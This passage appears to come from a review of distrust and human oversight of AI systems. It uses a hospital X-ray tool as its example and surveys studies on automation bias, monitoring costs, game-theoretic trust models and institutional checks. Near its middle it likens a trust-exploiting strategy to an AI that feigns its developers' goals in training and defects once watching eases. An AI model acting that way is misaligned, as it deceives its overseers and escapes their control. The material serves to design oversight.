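2. Discretion over something that matters to people is a form of power over them.
3. People who distrust a system withhold some of this discretion. They refuse the system, limit what it may do or monitor it.
4. Refusing, limiting and monitoring a system give people more control over what happens.

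The first premise combines Nickel's idea of discretion with one from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, a study of civilian and military AI research, quotes her definition of trustworthiness as a guarantee that the trusted party will act as expected "without any supervision". Taddeo and colleagues argued that AI systems that defend computers against attack do not deserve trust, because they are themselves vulnerable. They contrasted trust with reliance, by which they meant keeping some control over how the system performs its task.

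But trust and supervision can go together. Viehoff cites cases from Gordon in which people seem to trust someone yet monitor them. Parents who trust a babysitter may still phone home during the evening. So the first premise is not true by definition, but it is plausible as a generalisation, because people have limited attention and tend to focus it on what they doubt.

Maas's concern applies to the second premise. When a radiologist stops checking the tool, whoever can alter the tool gains, in practice, the discretion she gives up. The maker will then decide some cases that she used to decide, by choosing how faint a shadow must be for the tool to ignore it.

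The third premise links an attitude, distrust, to two actions, withholding discretion and monitoring. But a distrustful person can withhold discretion only if she had the authority to grant it, and she can monitor only if she has enough time and information.

The fourth premise is least obvious for refusal, since someone who refuses a system controls only whether anyone uses it on her, not how it works. Limits and monitoring fit the theory of tracking and tracing better than refusal does. A wary doctor can respond to facts about a patient that the tool doesn't take into account. She is also more likely to learn where the tool goes wrong, which she must know to answer for its use.

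### Refusing, limiting and monitoring a diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, and 20 of them show a tumour. Its radiologists find 17 of the 20. A company offers the hospital a tool that finds 18. The tool flags 100 X-rays a week and marks the other 900 as clear, including the two with tumours it misses. The company proposes that every patient with a flagged X-ray get a more detailed CT scan, and that nobody look at the other 900 X-rays.

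A hospital that trusted the tool completely would accept, find one more tumour a week than before, and free its radiologists for other work. But each week it would also send home two people with tumours whose X-rays no human had looked at.

The hospital could refuse the offer. This protects its patients from anything the company might do later, but the radiologists will go on missing three tumours a week instead of two. A patient might also refuse by asking for a radiologist to read her X-ray, but only if the hospital tells her about the tool and has a radiologist available. The tool would stay in place for everyone else.

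The hospital could limit the tool to sorting the queue, so that radiologists read the flagged scans first. The tool could then not send anyone home, but it would still have some influence, because a patient whose tumour it missed would wait longest. Alternatively, the hospital could let the tool clear scans only from the kinds of patient and X-ray machine on which the hospital had tested it. Scans from the portable machines on the wards, for instance, might still go to a radiologist. A contract that forbids the company to change the tool's settings without the hospital's agreement is also a limit, though it restricts the company's power rather than the tool's.

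**Monitoring.** Radiologists could also read all 1,000 X-rays themselves. If their mistakes were independent of the tool's, the two together would overlook only about one tumour every three weeks. In practice they would probably overlook more, because faint tumours are hard for both to find and because radiologists may defer to the tool. Monitoring also saves the radiologists no work.

With less work, the hospital could reread a random tenth of the cleared scans, or 90 a week. The sample would include a missed tumour about once every five weeks. Nine out of ten patients with missed tumours would still go home undiagnosed. Rereading a sample therefore gives the hospital some control over whether to keep using the tool, but it does little for the patients who come in that week.

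The hospital can combine these measures because trust and distrust can coexist. Its radiologists might trust the tool with ordinary X-rays and distrust it with X-rays from portable machines. Paaßen and colleagues think such a mixture is appropriate for anyone who understands a system well. Such a person can trust the system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with other tasks.

Research on medical AI often doesn't allow for this possibility. *Between map and maze*, a review of work on trust in healthcare AI, found that 17 of the 82 papers it examined mention distrust. Some treat it as a general attitude that is hard to influence, and others measure it on a single scale from complete distrust to complete trust. On such a scale, the radiologists would have to choose one point for all their X-rays. The papers also disagree about what causes distrust. One found that detailed information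 reduced trust, while another found that people became distrustful because they had too little information. A hospital therefore can't assume that giving its doctors more information will make them either more trusting or more careful.

### Healthy distrust

Hospitals and patients mostly want the same thing from an X-ray tool, which is to find tumours. Paaßen and colleagues discuss a case in which the interests of a health insurer and its customers conflict. The insurer uses a system to estimate how likely each person is to fall ill, then raises the premiums of people with high scores or refuses to insure them. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets various requirements. A customer may still distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues think she could be justified. The company would earn more by overestimating risks, whether or not it does so. She knows little about how the system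 calculates her score. She may also believe that a machine should never make a decision this important.

Certification does not address all of these reasons. An auditor can confirm that the scores are accurate now, but the company will still have a motive to inflate them later. Paaßen and colleagues complain that official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI encourage people to assume that the public will trust any system that meets them. A list of technical features does not settle whether people will trust a system, which is a question for psychology, or whether they should, which is a question for ethics.

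They use the term "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful stance towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. The same system can deserve distrust in one setting but not in another. For example, the customer would have much less reason to be wary of a high score if her own doctor used the insurer's program to decide whom to invite for early screening.

Paaßen and colleagues use the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to explain why the customer's position differs from the insurer's. Luhmann defined a risk as possible harm that results from one's own decision, and a danger as possible harm that comes from outside. Pirates were a risk to a sixteenth-century sailor who knew about them and chose to cross the Atlantic, but a danger to an enslaved man forced onto the same ship.

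Similarly, people who decide to use an AI system take a risk, while those whose cases it helps to decide face a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risk. On his view, it makes no sense to ask the insurer's customers to trust the scoring system, because they did not decide to use it. They can, however, criticise the arrangement as citizens.

A right to refuse turns part of a danger into a risk. If the hospital lets patients choose between the tool and a radiologist, what happens to them depends partly on their own decisions. Not everyone will welcome that choice. Paaßen and colleagues point out that once prenatal tests exist, expectant parents have to decide whether to take one, and that ignoring the test is also a decision. A frightened patient who knows nothing about radiology may not want to decide whether the tool or a radiologist reads her X-ray.

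Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Paaßen and colleagues argue that nobody can doubt everything at once, so anyone who distrusts one thing has to trust another. A doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis trusts her own experience of the disease. A computer scientist with no medical knowledge may reject the same diagnosis because he recognises a flaw in the image. Someone who distrusts the program after reading about racial bias in AI trusts the people who reported it. Paaßen and colleagues would judge whether distrust is healthy by looking at what the distrustful person trusts instead.

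This test is useful because it gives other people something to examine. They can ask how many cases of the disease the doctor has seen, or whether the reports of bias concerned a similar program. The test works less well when someone senses that something is not right about how an organisation uses AI but cannot yet explain why, which Paaßen and colleagues also count as healthy distrust. Such unease is a good reason to look more closely, but a much weaker reason to reject a system for good, since nobody can check what it is based on.

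Some people also have more reason to distrust a system than others. Paaßen and colleagues observe that white people may use a racially biased system without noticing what they are trusting, while others find that it keeps failing them. The people with the best reasons for distrust may then have the least influence over whether the system stays in use.

### Distrust without the power to act

Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that workplace rules or an application for welfare can force people to accept results they distrust. A woman who applies for benefits may suspect that the program checking her claim for fraud is unfair, but she still needs the money. Her suspicion might make her fill in the forms more carefully, but it takes no power away from the program or the agency that runs it, just as, in republican terms, distrusting a master does not make a slave any freer.

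The third premise therefore holds only for people who have some discretion to withhold, as the radiologist does and the patient usually does not. Paaßen and colleagues accept that institutions or regulators will have to act when individuals can do too little. Maas reaches a similar conclusion about freedom. Designers should aim to avoid domination, but making a system easier to explain isn't enough, because domination also depends on legal, political and economic structures. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* likewise describes distrust as socially beneficial when people channel it through proper oversight.

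Distrust can still matter to people who have no right to refuse, because it may help them win that right. Braun and colleagues stress the importance of distrust in public deliberation. One suspicious applicant changes nothing, but if thousands complain, a court or parliament may give applicants a right to have an official decide their claims. Somebody has to collect the complaints first, and Paaßen and colleagues note that only a few campaign groups and critical researchers do this.

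### Monitoring out of duty

People can also monitor a system they do not distrust. Suppose a laboratory technician tests a blood analyser every morning with a sample whose contents she knows, because the rules require it. The machine has never been wrong and she would be astonished if it were, but she would notice any error from the test result.

Paaßen and colleagues suggest that human overseers need some level of distrust because they must at least anticipate the possibility of failure. This use of "distrust" is too broad, because the technician knows that any machine can break down but is not wary of this one. A more convincing account is that whoever wrote the rule was wary on her behalf. This is the idea behind institutionalised distrust, in which people design rules and offices to allow for the possibility that those in charge may be incompetent or badly motivated.

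How well duty can replace distrust probably depends on the task. The technician only has to compare two numbers. A radiologist who rereads an X-ray the tool has cleared must search for a faint shadow it may have missed, and she could stop after two seconds without anyone knowing. She will search longer if she believes a shadow might be there. In many states, Cigna's doctors had a duty to review files, but according to the reporters they did not open them.

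### Distrust in the wrong place

Experiments suggest that a distrustful mindset makes people better at resisting false information but also more likely to reject true information. Suppose the radiologists may cancel any CT scan that the tool recommends. After hearing about a few embarrassing errors, they start to overrule it freely, and each week they cancel the scans of two patients who do have tumours. The radiologists now have more control over diagnosis, but patients are less safe because the hospital finds only 16 tumours a week, fewer than before it bought the tool.

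People can also distrust a technology when the problem is its owner. If an insurer's customers campaign against "the algorithm", the company can replace it with a simple risk table and raise the same premiums. The customers should object to what the company does with the risk scores.

Paaßen and colleagues also raise the objection that distrust may stop people from using systems that would benefit them. They ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust, and answer that the delay is worthwhile for many present uses of AI. Past systems have discriminated against people, stolen data and been used for surveillance, and people need time to understand a new proposal and decide whether they want it.

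This answer is persuasive for the insurer, whose customers lose little if it waits. It is weaker for the hospital, where radiologists would miss about 50 tumours that the tool would have found for each year of waiting. But this is mainly an objection to refusing the tool, because a hospital that limits and monitors it can stay wary of it and still get much of the benefit.

### Trust that rests on control

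Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, see meaningful human control as what justifies trust in a machine. They think what people now call trust in AI is really functional reliance, based on how well people expect a system to perform. They consider this reliance risky for two reasons. Users who cannot see how a system works may acquire a false sense of security, which a friendly, humanlike design makes worse. Reliance can also open a responsibility gap, because so many people contribute to a system.

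Wang and Liu use the tracking condition to counter the false sense of security. They adopt the moral boundaries that Siebert and colleagues proposed, and want designers to make a system's limits visible so that users trust it only as far as it is reliable. For example, a medical tool could show how uncertain each result is, where its training data has gaps and which patients it suits.

The tracing condition is meant to address the responsibility gap. Nobody should be held responsible for a system unless they have the authority and ability to control it. Records should also link designers' and users' decisions to what the system later does. If a hospital logs its AI tool's version and training data and the circumstances of each use, investigators can find out after a missed tumour what happened and who made the relevant decisions.

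The two views are compatible if distrust comes first. A wary hospital might have its radiologists read every X-ray during the first year and record what the tool missed. If the record is good, the hospital has grounds to trust the tool with more. Because it distrusted the tool, the hospital set up controls that gave it evidence it could not have got from the company's brochure.

But if trusting a system means supervising it less, trust may weaken the control that justified it. Suppose the hospital stops all rereading after its good first year. The company then updates the software, and the tool starts to miss five tumours a week instead of two. Nobody at the hospital would know until patients came back with symptoms. If radiologists had kept rereading 90 cleared scans a week, they could have expected to find a missed tumour about every two weeks instead of every five, and within a few months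 somebody would probably have asked why.

The hospital can avoid this by trusting the tool with most individual scans while still checking it as a whole. The hospital then trusts an arrangement that includes the radiologists, the records and the weekly sample. Taddeo and colleagues would probably call this reliance, since people keep some control.

Wang and Liu themselves warn that a long run of good performance weakens users' ability to stay sceptical. Making the weekly sample a fixed duty is therefore safer than relying on radiologists to check when they feel suspicious. The duty can ensure that a radiologist sees 90 X-rays every week, but nearly all of them really will be clear, and she still has to examine each one as if it might not be.

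## How people supervise AI and whether distrust helps them

A radiologist who must reread X-rays cleared by an AI may still overlook a tumour that it missed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions that a supervisor must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

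### What an effective supervisor needs

A supervisor has causal power if she can change what the system does, or at least the consequences. A radiologist, for example, has it if she can call a patient back for another scan. A supervisor whose stop button is broken, or whose objections nobody reads, has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options".

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The supervisor has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge can have gaps, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

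Self-control means that the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out. Drugs, lack of sleep or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, the oversight becomes ineffective. Rereading X-rays that are nearly all clear is a similar job.

Finally, the supervisor must want to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their proper weight. A racist who oversees a university admissions program might meet the other three conditions and still overrule the program whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

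Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Cigna's doctors had the power to approve a claim, and their judgment was presumably unimpaired, but they never opened the files. Read literally, the definition would excuse them for not knowing what they had chosen not to find out. The tracing condition deals with this better because it also covers people who were in a position to understand, so a supervisor who could have looked and did not is still responsible, even though she is ineffective.

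Causal power and knowledge also seem to affect how responsible supervisors feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed. They felt less knowledgeable than participants who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A supervisor whose options give her no meaningful choice may therefore stop regarding the outcome as her concern.

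Working conditions can help or hinder a supervisor. A manager who must both pick the best applicants and guard against unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. Requiring supervisors to justify every override in writing could make them more careful, but it could also lead them to let errors pass to avoid the report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that designers can make good intentions more likely by making the work more satisfying, though they may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions.

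Distrust isn't part of any of the four conditions, but it could help a supervisor meet two of them by keeping her attentive during a dull task and giving her a reason to look for facts that the system left out. But a supervisor who is too eager to find fault might overrule the system when it is right.

### Why supervisors often fail

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the tool raised no alarm, and errors of commission, as when she follows the tool's advice despite evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

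Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared this kind of evidence with what governments were asking of supervisors. He collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two controversial American risk-scoring tools. Some documents only restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others gave officials discretion to depart from the machine's advice. The most demanding called for "meaningful" oversight, which generally required officials to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it, and avoid relying on it too much.

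Green concluded that people cannot reliably do any of these things well. Some of his evidence concerns over-reliance. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

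People also sometimes reject an AI system's advice without good reason. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their disagreement with the algorithm added racial bias to the decisions.

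In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, but tried to make them warier of it by requiring that a list of concerns about the tool accompany the score. Green objects that the court gave judges conflicting guidance, because it also praised such scores for their accuracy. Judges can learn from the list that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

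Green's second criticism is that oversight policies give governments a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, and then blame that human when she doesn't. He argues that if an algorithm is bad enough to need frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

His review is some years old and covers government algorithms, many of them simple risk scores. Some of the judges' overrides may also have reflected factors the scores left out. Green mentions a more encouraging example, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of a screening tool's errors. But he makes a good case that governments should test oversight rather than assume it works. Recent experiments have tested whether supervisors do better when warned about the system.

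### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a made-up disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient had the disease. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

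One group read beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. A second group read the same information stated as 80 per cent correct. The third group read nothing about the AI's accuracy. The table shows how often each group misclassified the 40/60 samples.

| What the students read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
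| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute found that people who read about the AI's errors did reliably better than people who read nothing, but only for the second half of the AI's mistakes. The group that read about the AI's accuracy fell between the two and did not differ reliably from the group that read about errors. Once the AI was gone, there were no reliable differences between any of the groups. The overall effect was small, with the groups accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation that other effects left unexplained.

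The warning did not make the students reject good advice. All three groups performed about equally well on the samples the AI labelled correctly. This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to supervise because the students could see for themselves which colour predominated. A judge who doubts a risk score cannot check in the same way whether the defendant will reoffend.

Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, which was closer to the true figure of 17 per cent than any other group's estimate. Yet they followed the AI's mistakes more often than any other group. So people can know roughly how often a system fails without using that knowledge to question particular outputs.

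In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In a third, with 243 people, even participants who had both the biased AI and a warning made more errors on the task than those who worked alone.

An earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found the same harm without any warning. In one of its experiments, 100 people who had help from a biased AI made more errors on the relevant samples than 99 who did not, and they continued to make more errors after the AI was removed. The difference between the groups accounted for about 17 per cent of the remaining variation. The comparison with the 4 per cent in the warning experiment is rough because the designs differ, but it suggests that a biased AI can do more harm than a short warning prevents.

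A supervisor who has worked with a biased system for months may also have picked up its bias. If she now makes the same mistakes, having her take over from the system will not help much.

### Telling people to distrust

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested distrust more directly in four experiments, two in a laboratory and two online, with 131 people in all. In two of the experiments, participants sorted geometric figures into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. Everyone did the task alone first, then returned on another day to do it with advice from what they believed was an AI.

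Peters and Scharlau had made up the advice to control its quality. It was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, then about 75, 60 and 45 per cent in successive blocks, before returning to 90. All participants read that the AI generally performed well but could make errors, and that they should make use of it. Half also read that its errors could be obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

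The researchers measured performance by how well people could tell the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 means guessing. The average score rose from 0.95 without the AI to 1.83 with it. Participants urged to be cautious improved by 0.85, and the others by 0.89. The instruction to distrust therefore brought no overall benefit. Only one of the four experiments showed the expected advantage.

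Wrong advice lowered the cautious group's score by 0.64 and the other group's by 0.68, a difference that could easily be chance. Correct advice raised their scores by about 1.4 and 1.5 respectively, a difference that was also small but more reliable. At best, the cautious participants relied slightly less on bad advice, but they also made less use of good advice.

Both groups made many mistakes, both when the AI was wrong and when it was right. When participants had been right alone and the AI then gave the wrong answer, they switched to the wrong answer about 35 per cent of the time. When they had been wrong alone and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer about 26 per cent of the time. The instruction made almost no difference to either figure. Some answers would have changed without any advice, because people sometimes guessed.

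These results are surprising in light of earlier psychological research. Schul and colleagues argued in 2008 that distrust helps people in unusual environments, where the routine response is likely to be wrong. Ruth Mayo has stressed that distrust also leads people to reject true information. The blocks in which the AI's advice deteriorated seem to be the kind of environment where distrust should help. In those blocks the cautious group scored 1.4 and the other group 1.3, a difference in the expected direction but too small to mean much.

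Perhaps the instruction failed to make people distrustful. On average, participants in the cautious group reported slightly more distrust and slightly less trust than the others, but these differences could have been due to chance. If so, the experiment shows that a paragraph of advice at the start is a weak way to create distrust, but it provides less evidence about supervisors who really are wary.

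The participants' own ratings suggest how such supervisors might perform. Those who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) and gained less from right advice (−0.26). Distrust had no clear link to overall performance. This fits the idea that distrust reduces one kind of error but increases the other. However, skill might explain part of the pattern, since people who are good at a task may be more critical of an AI and have less to gain from its help.

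### Should researchers measure trust and distrust separately?

Researchers often aim for "appropriate" trust, meaning that people should trust a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that raising or lowering trust cannot achieve this. If people neglect a useful system, raising their trust makes them readier to rely on it. But if they rely on it too much, lowering their trust isn't enough, because they also need to recognise reasons not to rely on it in a particular case.

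Peters and Visser observe that an influential definition of trust leaves out the ability to monitor or control the trusted party. Roger Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party regardless of that ability. Two radiologists might be equally willing to use an AI tool even if only one of them can spot its typical mistakes, and they would then get the same score on a trust questionnaire.

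Peters and Scharlau therefore treat distrust as a dimension separate from trust, one that includes scepticism and vigilance. Someone high in both would use a system while double-checking some of its output. That sounds like a good supervisor, and like what Paaßen and colleagues mean by healthy distrust. Yet only 14 per cent of studies on appropriate trust consider distrust, according to a review that Peters and Scharlau cite.

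Their own data give limited support to separating trust from distrust. The two attitudes showed nearly opposite patterns. For example, people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often, and people who reported more distrust followed it less often. A single scale running from distrust to trust would produce the same pattern. But participants answered only one question about each attitude, and both questions concerned the AI's advice in general, not particular kinds of case.

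*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes measuring people's visual attention as well as their reported attitudes and their decisions to follow advice, because those two measures do not fully capture whether people notice errors or know when to expect them. For control, what a supervisor looks at probably matters more than whether she calls her attitude trust or distrust.

### When is a check worth its cost?

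Checking takes time, so a supervisor has to decide which outputs to check. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the value of the time the check takes. On average, a check prevents a loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worth making if this is more than *c*.

For example, an uncaught error might cost 10,000 euros, and a check might cost 20 euros and catch half of all errors. Checking then saves money on average if *p* × 0.5 × 10,000 is more than 20, so *p* must be above 0.4 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

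| Error rate | Cost without checks | Cost with every case checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 errors) | 100,000 | 20,000 for checks + 50,000 for missed errors = 70,000 |
| 0.4% (4 errors) | 40,000 | 20,000 + 20,000 = 40,000 |
| 0.1% (1 error) | 10,000 | 20,000 + 5,000 = 25,000 |

With these figures, it is worth checking every time, even though a system that is right 99 times out of 100 may feel very reliable. A supervisor who trusts such a system enough to check nothing makes her organisation 30,000 euros worse off. If the error rate is only 0.1 per cent, a supervisor who checks everything wastes 15,000 euros. The right amount of distrust therefore depends on the stakes, the cost of checking and the system's accuracy. At 1,000 euros per error, for example, checking would save money only above an error rate of 4 per cent.

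The calculation so far assumes that checks are equally good whatever the supervisor's attitude. If she expects to find nothing and hardly looks, she might catch one error in ten instead of one in two. At an error rate of 1 per cent, checking everything would then cost 20,000 euros for the checks and 90,000 for the errors she missed. The total of 110,000 euros is more than the cost of not checking at all. Distrust can therefore affect both whether she checks and how carefully she does it.

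A distrustful supervisor may also overturn correct outputs. If she wrongly reverses 5 per cent of them, and each reversal costs 1,000 euros, that adds almost 50,000 euros to the 70,000 in the first row of the table. The organisation would again have done better without any checks. This can also happen in practice, as it did with the judges who detained people against an algorithm's advice, where the defendants bore the harm.

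Selective distrust, which means checking only the cases where the tool is known to fail more often, can do better than checking everything or nothing. Eight of the ten errors in the 1,000 cases might occur among the 100 X-rays from portable machines. Checking only those 100 costs 2,000 euros and catches four errors. The six remaining errors cost 60,000 euros, so the total is 62,000, less than the cost of checking everything. The other 900 X-rays have an error rate of about 0.2 per cent, too low to justify the cost of checking them.

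The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who suffers from an error. Cigna would have paid for the doctors' time, while patients bore much of the loss from a wrong denial. An insurer that counted only its own costs would check too little, even if it calculated correctly. The calculation should include the losses of everyone affected, although it is hard to put a monetary value on a missed tumour or a month in jail.

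A supervisor also has to know how often the AI makes errors, and she can usually learn this only by checking its work. Even a check that finds no errors therefore has some value. How often she should keep checking depends partly on whether anyone would benefit from her inattention.

### Trust as less frequent checking

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled this problem mathematically. In their model, trusting a partner means checking its behaviour less often. They give the example of a shopping chatbot, which can recommend what suits the customer or try to sell her something more expensive. She cannot easily tell which it has done, and finding out takes time.

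They model such dealings as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the other loses 1. Two players meet for 50 rounds on average. A player who checks what her partner did loses 0.25 points.

The players use five strategies. Some always cooperate and some always defect. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, so they have to check it every round. Trusting cooperators play tit-for-tat until their partner has cooperated for three rounds, then keep cooperating and check with a probability of one in four. If they catch their partner defecting, they return to tit-for-tat permanently. Exploiters cooperate until they have won this trust and then defect.

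Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy would dominate in a simulated population of 100 players, who copied high scorers and occasionally tried something new. Trusting cooperators were the most common as long as a check took no more than about 0.3 points off a player's score. When there was no deduction, tit-for-tat did about as well. When the deduction was very large, players who always defected took over.

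In the model, when checking reduced a player's score, trusting cooperators did best with an intermediate rate of checking. In a 50-round game, a player who has come to trust an exploiter loses about 4 rounds before she catches it if she checks a quarter of the time, but about 21 if she checks one round in 25. Over the whole game, the rarer checks raise her score by about 2.5 points against an honest partner but lower it by about 13 against an exploiter. Checking so rarely is therefore worthwhile only if honest partners outnumber exploiters by more than five to one.

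Trusting strategies increased cooperation overall when each check reduced a player's payoff by a moderate or large amount. They reduced cooperation when checks took little from the payoff and trusting players hardly ever made them, because exploiters then flourished. Exploiters also did best in short games with very high stakes, where one betrayal earned more than the rest of the relationship. This is a reason to keep checking a system that makes a few very important decisions, even if it has a good record with small ones.

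*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and added accidental mistakes. Tit-for-tat players answer a partner's accident by defecting, the partner retaliates, and cooperation can collapse. Trusting players overlook accidents that happen in rounds they do not check, so the relationship survives. Constant distrust can therefore harm dealings between people. This applies less well to an X-ray tool, because overlooking the tool's failure to spot a tumour does not save the patient.

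Perret and colleagues also compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues other goals once they stop watching closely. They suggest that a version of the model with realistic payoffs could help developers decide how often to audit such a system. The model applies to the hospital even if the X-ray tool doesn't behave like this, because the tool's maker might maintain it well during the trial year and then spend less on it once the hospital stops testing.

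Han and colleagues simplified their model a great deal. They fixed how long it takes to win trust and how often trusting players check, so players cannot adjust either in response to experience. Once a player loses trust, it never returns. Exploiters always know when their partner starts to trust them, which makes the model harsher on trusting players than real life usually is. A hospital can make exploitation harder by rereading a random selection of X-rays and not telling the company which ones.

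The model also assumes that a player who checks always discovers what her partner did, but real checks can fail. For example, a tired radiologist may look at a shadow on a scan and miss it.

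## Institutions that assume supervisors may fail

A hospital that knows its radiologists sometimes miss a shadow can have someone reread part of their work without suspecting any particular radiologist. Democracies similarly hold elections, divide power between several bodies and let citizens go to court, because anyone in office might be incompetent or corrupt. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applied this approach to the people who supervise AI.

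### How distrust can produce trust

Distrust damages friendships and workplaces, but the more people trust one another, the more often someone will betray them. In 1998 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed solving this problem by building distrust into a society's institutions deeply enough that people can risk trusting each other in daily life.

The jury is one of his examples. A court that uses twelve jurors instead of one allows for the possibility that some are corrupt. No juror needs to feel accused, because the court would use twelve people whoever they were. The separation of powers works similarly, since judges can overturn a government's decision whether or not anyone thinks this government is worse than others.

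Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argues that democracy encourages trust by institutionalising distrust. He adds that this works best when institutions act on that distrust only after serious breaches of trust. People can then turn to the courts for protection but rarely need to.

Patients might likewise have more reason to trust an X-ray tool if the hospital rereads a sample of cleared scans and publishes the results. Laux points out that an institution can make itself more trustworthy but cannot make people trust it. He also cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, so an organisation could gain their trust without becoming more trustworthy, by appointing a supervisor who does nothing.

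Ahrens, in a University of Chicago dissertation, raises the objection that distrust may not stay inside the institutions. In a two-party system, for example, it can spread to the citizens on each side. A hospital could spread distrust in a similar way if it used the rereading to rank its radiologists by name.

### Supervisors who decide and supervisors who review

Laux calls supervisors "first-degree" if they can influence the original decision. A doctor who considers an AI tool's suggestion before choosing a treatment is one example. "Second-degree" supervisors review a decision afterwards and can only correct it. Meta has both. Its moderators decide whether some posts stay up, and its Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

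Nobody can step in before a fully automated system makes a decision. But its developers still influence what it decides, for example by choosing how suspicious a card payment must look before the system blocks it. Laux would give developers some oversight duties if their system keeps changing after release and its users could not oversee it effectively on their own.

Supervisors in either role may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. This gives Laux four problem areas:

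| | Lack of competence | Wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| People who can change the decision | A doctor cannot tell when the tool's advice is wrong | An insurer's doctor has no time to open the file |
| People who review it afterwards | An auditor knows too little statistics to detect bias | An auditor is lenient because he wants the developer to hire him again |

The doctor has to know medicine and how to work with the tool, while the auditor may need statistics more than a medical degree. The two may also be prone to different mistakes. Laux cites experiments in which laypeople followed advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. He infers that untrained reviewers may be especially likely to side with a program over another person's decision. Experts who make the decision themselves may instead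 give the program's advice too little weight.

### Laux's six principles

Sztompka's later work lists twelve democratic principles that institutionalise distrust, and Laux condenses them into six. Laux intends these six mainly for public bodies but thinks they can also be useful in the private sector. Braithwaite (1997) had already extended the separation of powers to private businesses.

**Justification** requires an organisation to give reasons for using an AI system and for its plan to supervise the system. Laux supports Green's proposal that public agencies test how well people and an algorithm work together before adopting the algorithm. He would also test how incentives affect supervisors, so this principle addresses all four problem areas. It works best when people agree on what to measure. A hospital can count missed tumours, but officials who claim that supervisors make welfare decisions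 fairer must first agree on what is fair.

**Periodical mandates** limit how long a reviewer stays in the job. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's work has a reason to overlook problems, so another auditor should eventually take over. Rotation improves reviewers' incentives but may reduce their competence.

**Collective decisions** make it harder for one person with bad motives to get her way, whether she makes decisions or reviews them. A group with varied experience may also judge better than its members would alone. Laux is less certain of this benefit, because groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors.

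**Limited competence of institutions** refers to limits on an institution's powers, not its skill. A body that oversees AI may try to expand its powers, and others may defer to it because it seems to understand the technology. Laux therefore wants several reviewing bodies with similar expertise that can check one another. This mainly improves reviewers' incentives, but he suggests that competition between oversight providers could also improve their skill. If developers choose their own auditors, however, competition may reward the most lenient ones, so it is likely to help only if someone else chooses them.

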